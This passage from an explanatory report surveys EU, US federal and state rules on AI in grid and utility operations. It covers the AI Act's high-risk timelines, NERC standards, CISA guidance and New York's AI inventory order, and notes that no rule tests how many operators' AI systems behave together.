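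The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software meant only to optimise performance does not have a safety function, but a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. An optimiser that cuts an office building's cooling bill is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, while one that directly controls a power station could be covered even if its maker sells it as a way to save fuel. Ordering agents and crop advice mostly seem to be outside the rules.

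Systems already in use before the rules start in December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Other units of the same type and model can also stay outside the rules, even if a company installs them later, so suppliers have a reason to bring products to market before that date. It is less clear how much retraining of a learned controller would count as a change of design.

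The European Union moved its detailed AI requirements for factory machinery into a separate law on machinery. The European Commission has to write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### What applies in the United States

NERC's reliability standards were not written for AI, but they bind American grid companies whatever software they use. Federal regulators can penalise unintentional violations. It is unresolved whether a violation caused by an AI's decision would be treated like one caused by a person (Mondaq, 2026).

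NERC's security standards also affect how companies can use AI. CIP-005 requires a controlled boundary around critical networks, CIP-007 covers the security of each system inside it, and CIP-010 requires companies to manage changes to how these systems are configured. A model that retrains every day, like the one in the Trane buildings, could be hard to fit into that process.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners give their strongest warning about language models, which they say should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial plants. They also advise owners to send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network, and to insist on contracts that let them switch AI features off.

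The state commissions that oversee local utilities had issued no formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, according to Mondaq, though Arizona had opened an inquiry. On 17 September, New York's commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission was concerned about false outputs, cyberattacks and growing dependency on AI, and that it will compare the utilities' policies with accepted frameworks. The order requests information but doesn't yet set rules for how utilities may use AI.

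| Who | What they have to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI for EU infrastructure | Assess risks, document, test, and build in logs and oversight | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU companies that use it | Oversee it, follow instructions and keep logs | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Makers of machinery with AI safety components | Meet AI requirements in the EU's machinery law | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
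| US grid companies | Meet NERC's reliability and security standards | Binding now |
| Owners of critical infrastructure in the countries behind the CISA guidance | Test in stages, keep a fallback, train staff and log decisions | Voluntary |
| New York utilities | List AI uses and disclose policies | Reports due in mid-November 2026 |

### Rules on interactions between operators

None of these rules requires anyone to test how AI systems from many companies behave together before they go into use. The AI Act comes close, because it will require high-risk systems to cope with errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. But each provider assesses its own product, so a hundred providers could all meet this requirement without anyone checking how their products behave when they all respond to the same price or fault.

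Federal regulators give electricity markets some protection after the fact by monitoring trading for manipulation. Mondaq warns that generators with similar AI bidding models could face accusations of collusion even if they never intended to coordinate. Because regulators look for unfair prices, they could miss systems that bid honestly but still make the grid unstable.

NERC's standards require companies to coordinate some protective equipment, and grid planners study how the system would cope with losing major parts. These are the nearest existing model for a rule on interactions. PJM's proposal on how large computing sites should ride through disturbances would extend this approach to customers, and would apply whether or not a site used AI.

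A regulator would first have to know which systems the companies share. New York's inventories could help, although the commission ordered them mainly to review each utility's own practices. If the reports name suppliers and models, the commission could count how many utilities depend on the same supplier or model, which no utility can work out from its own records.
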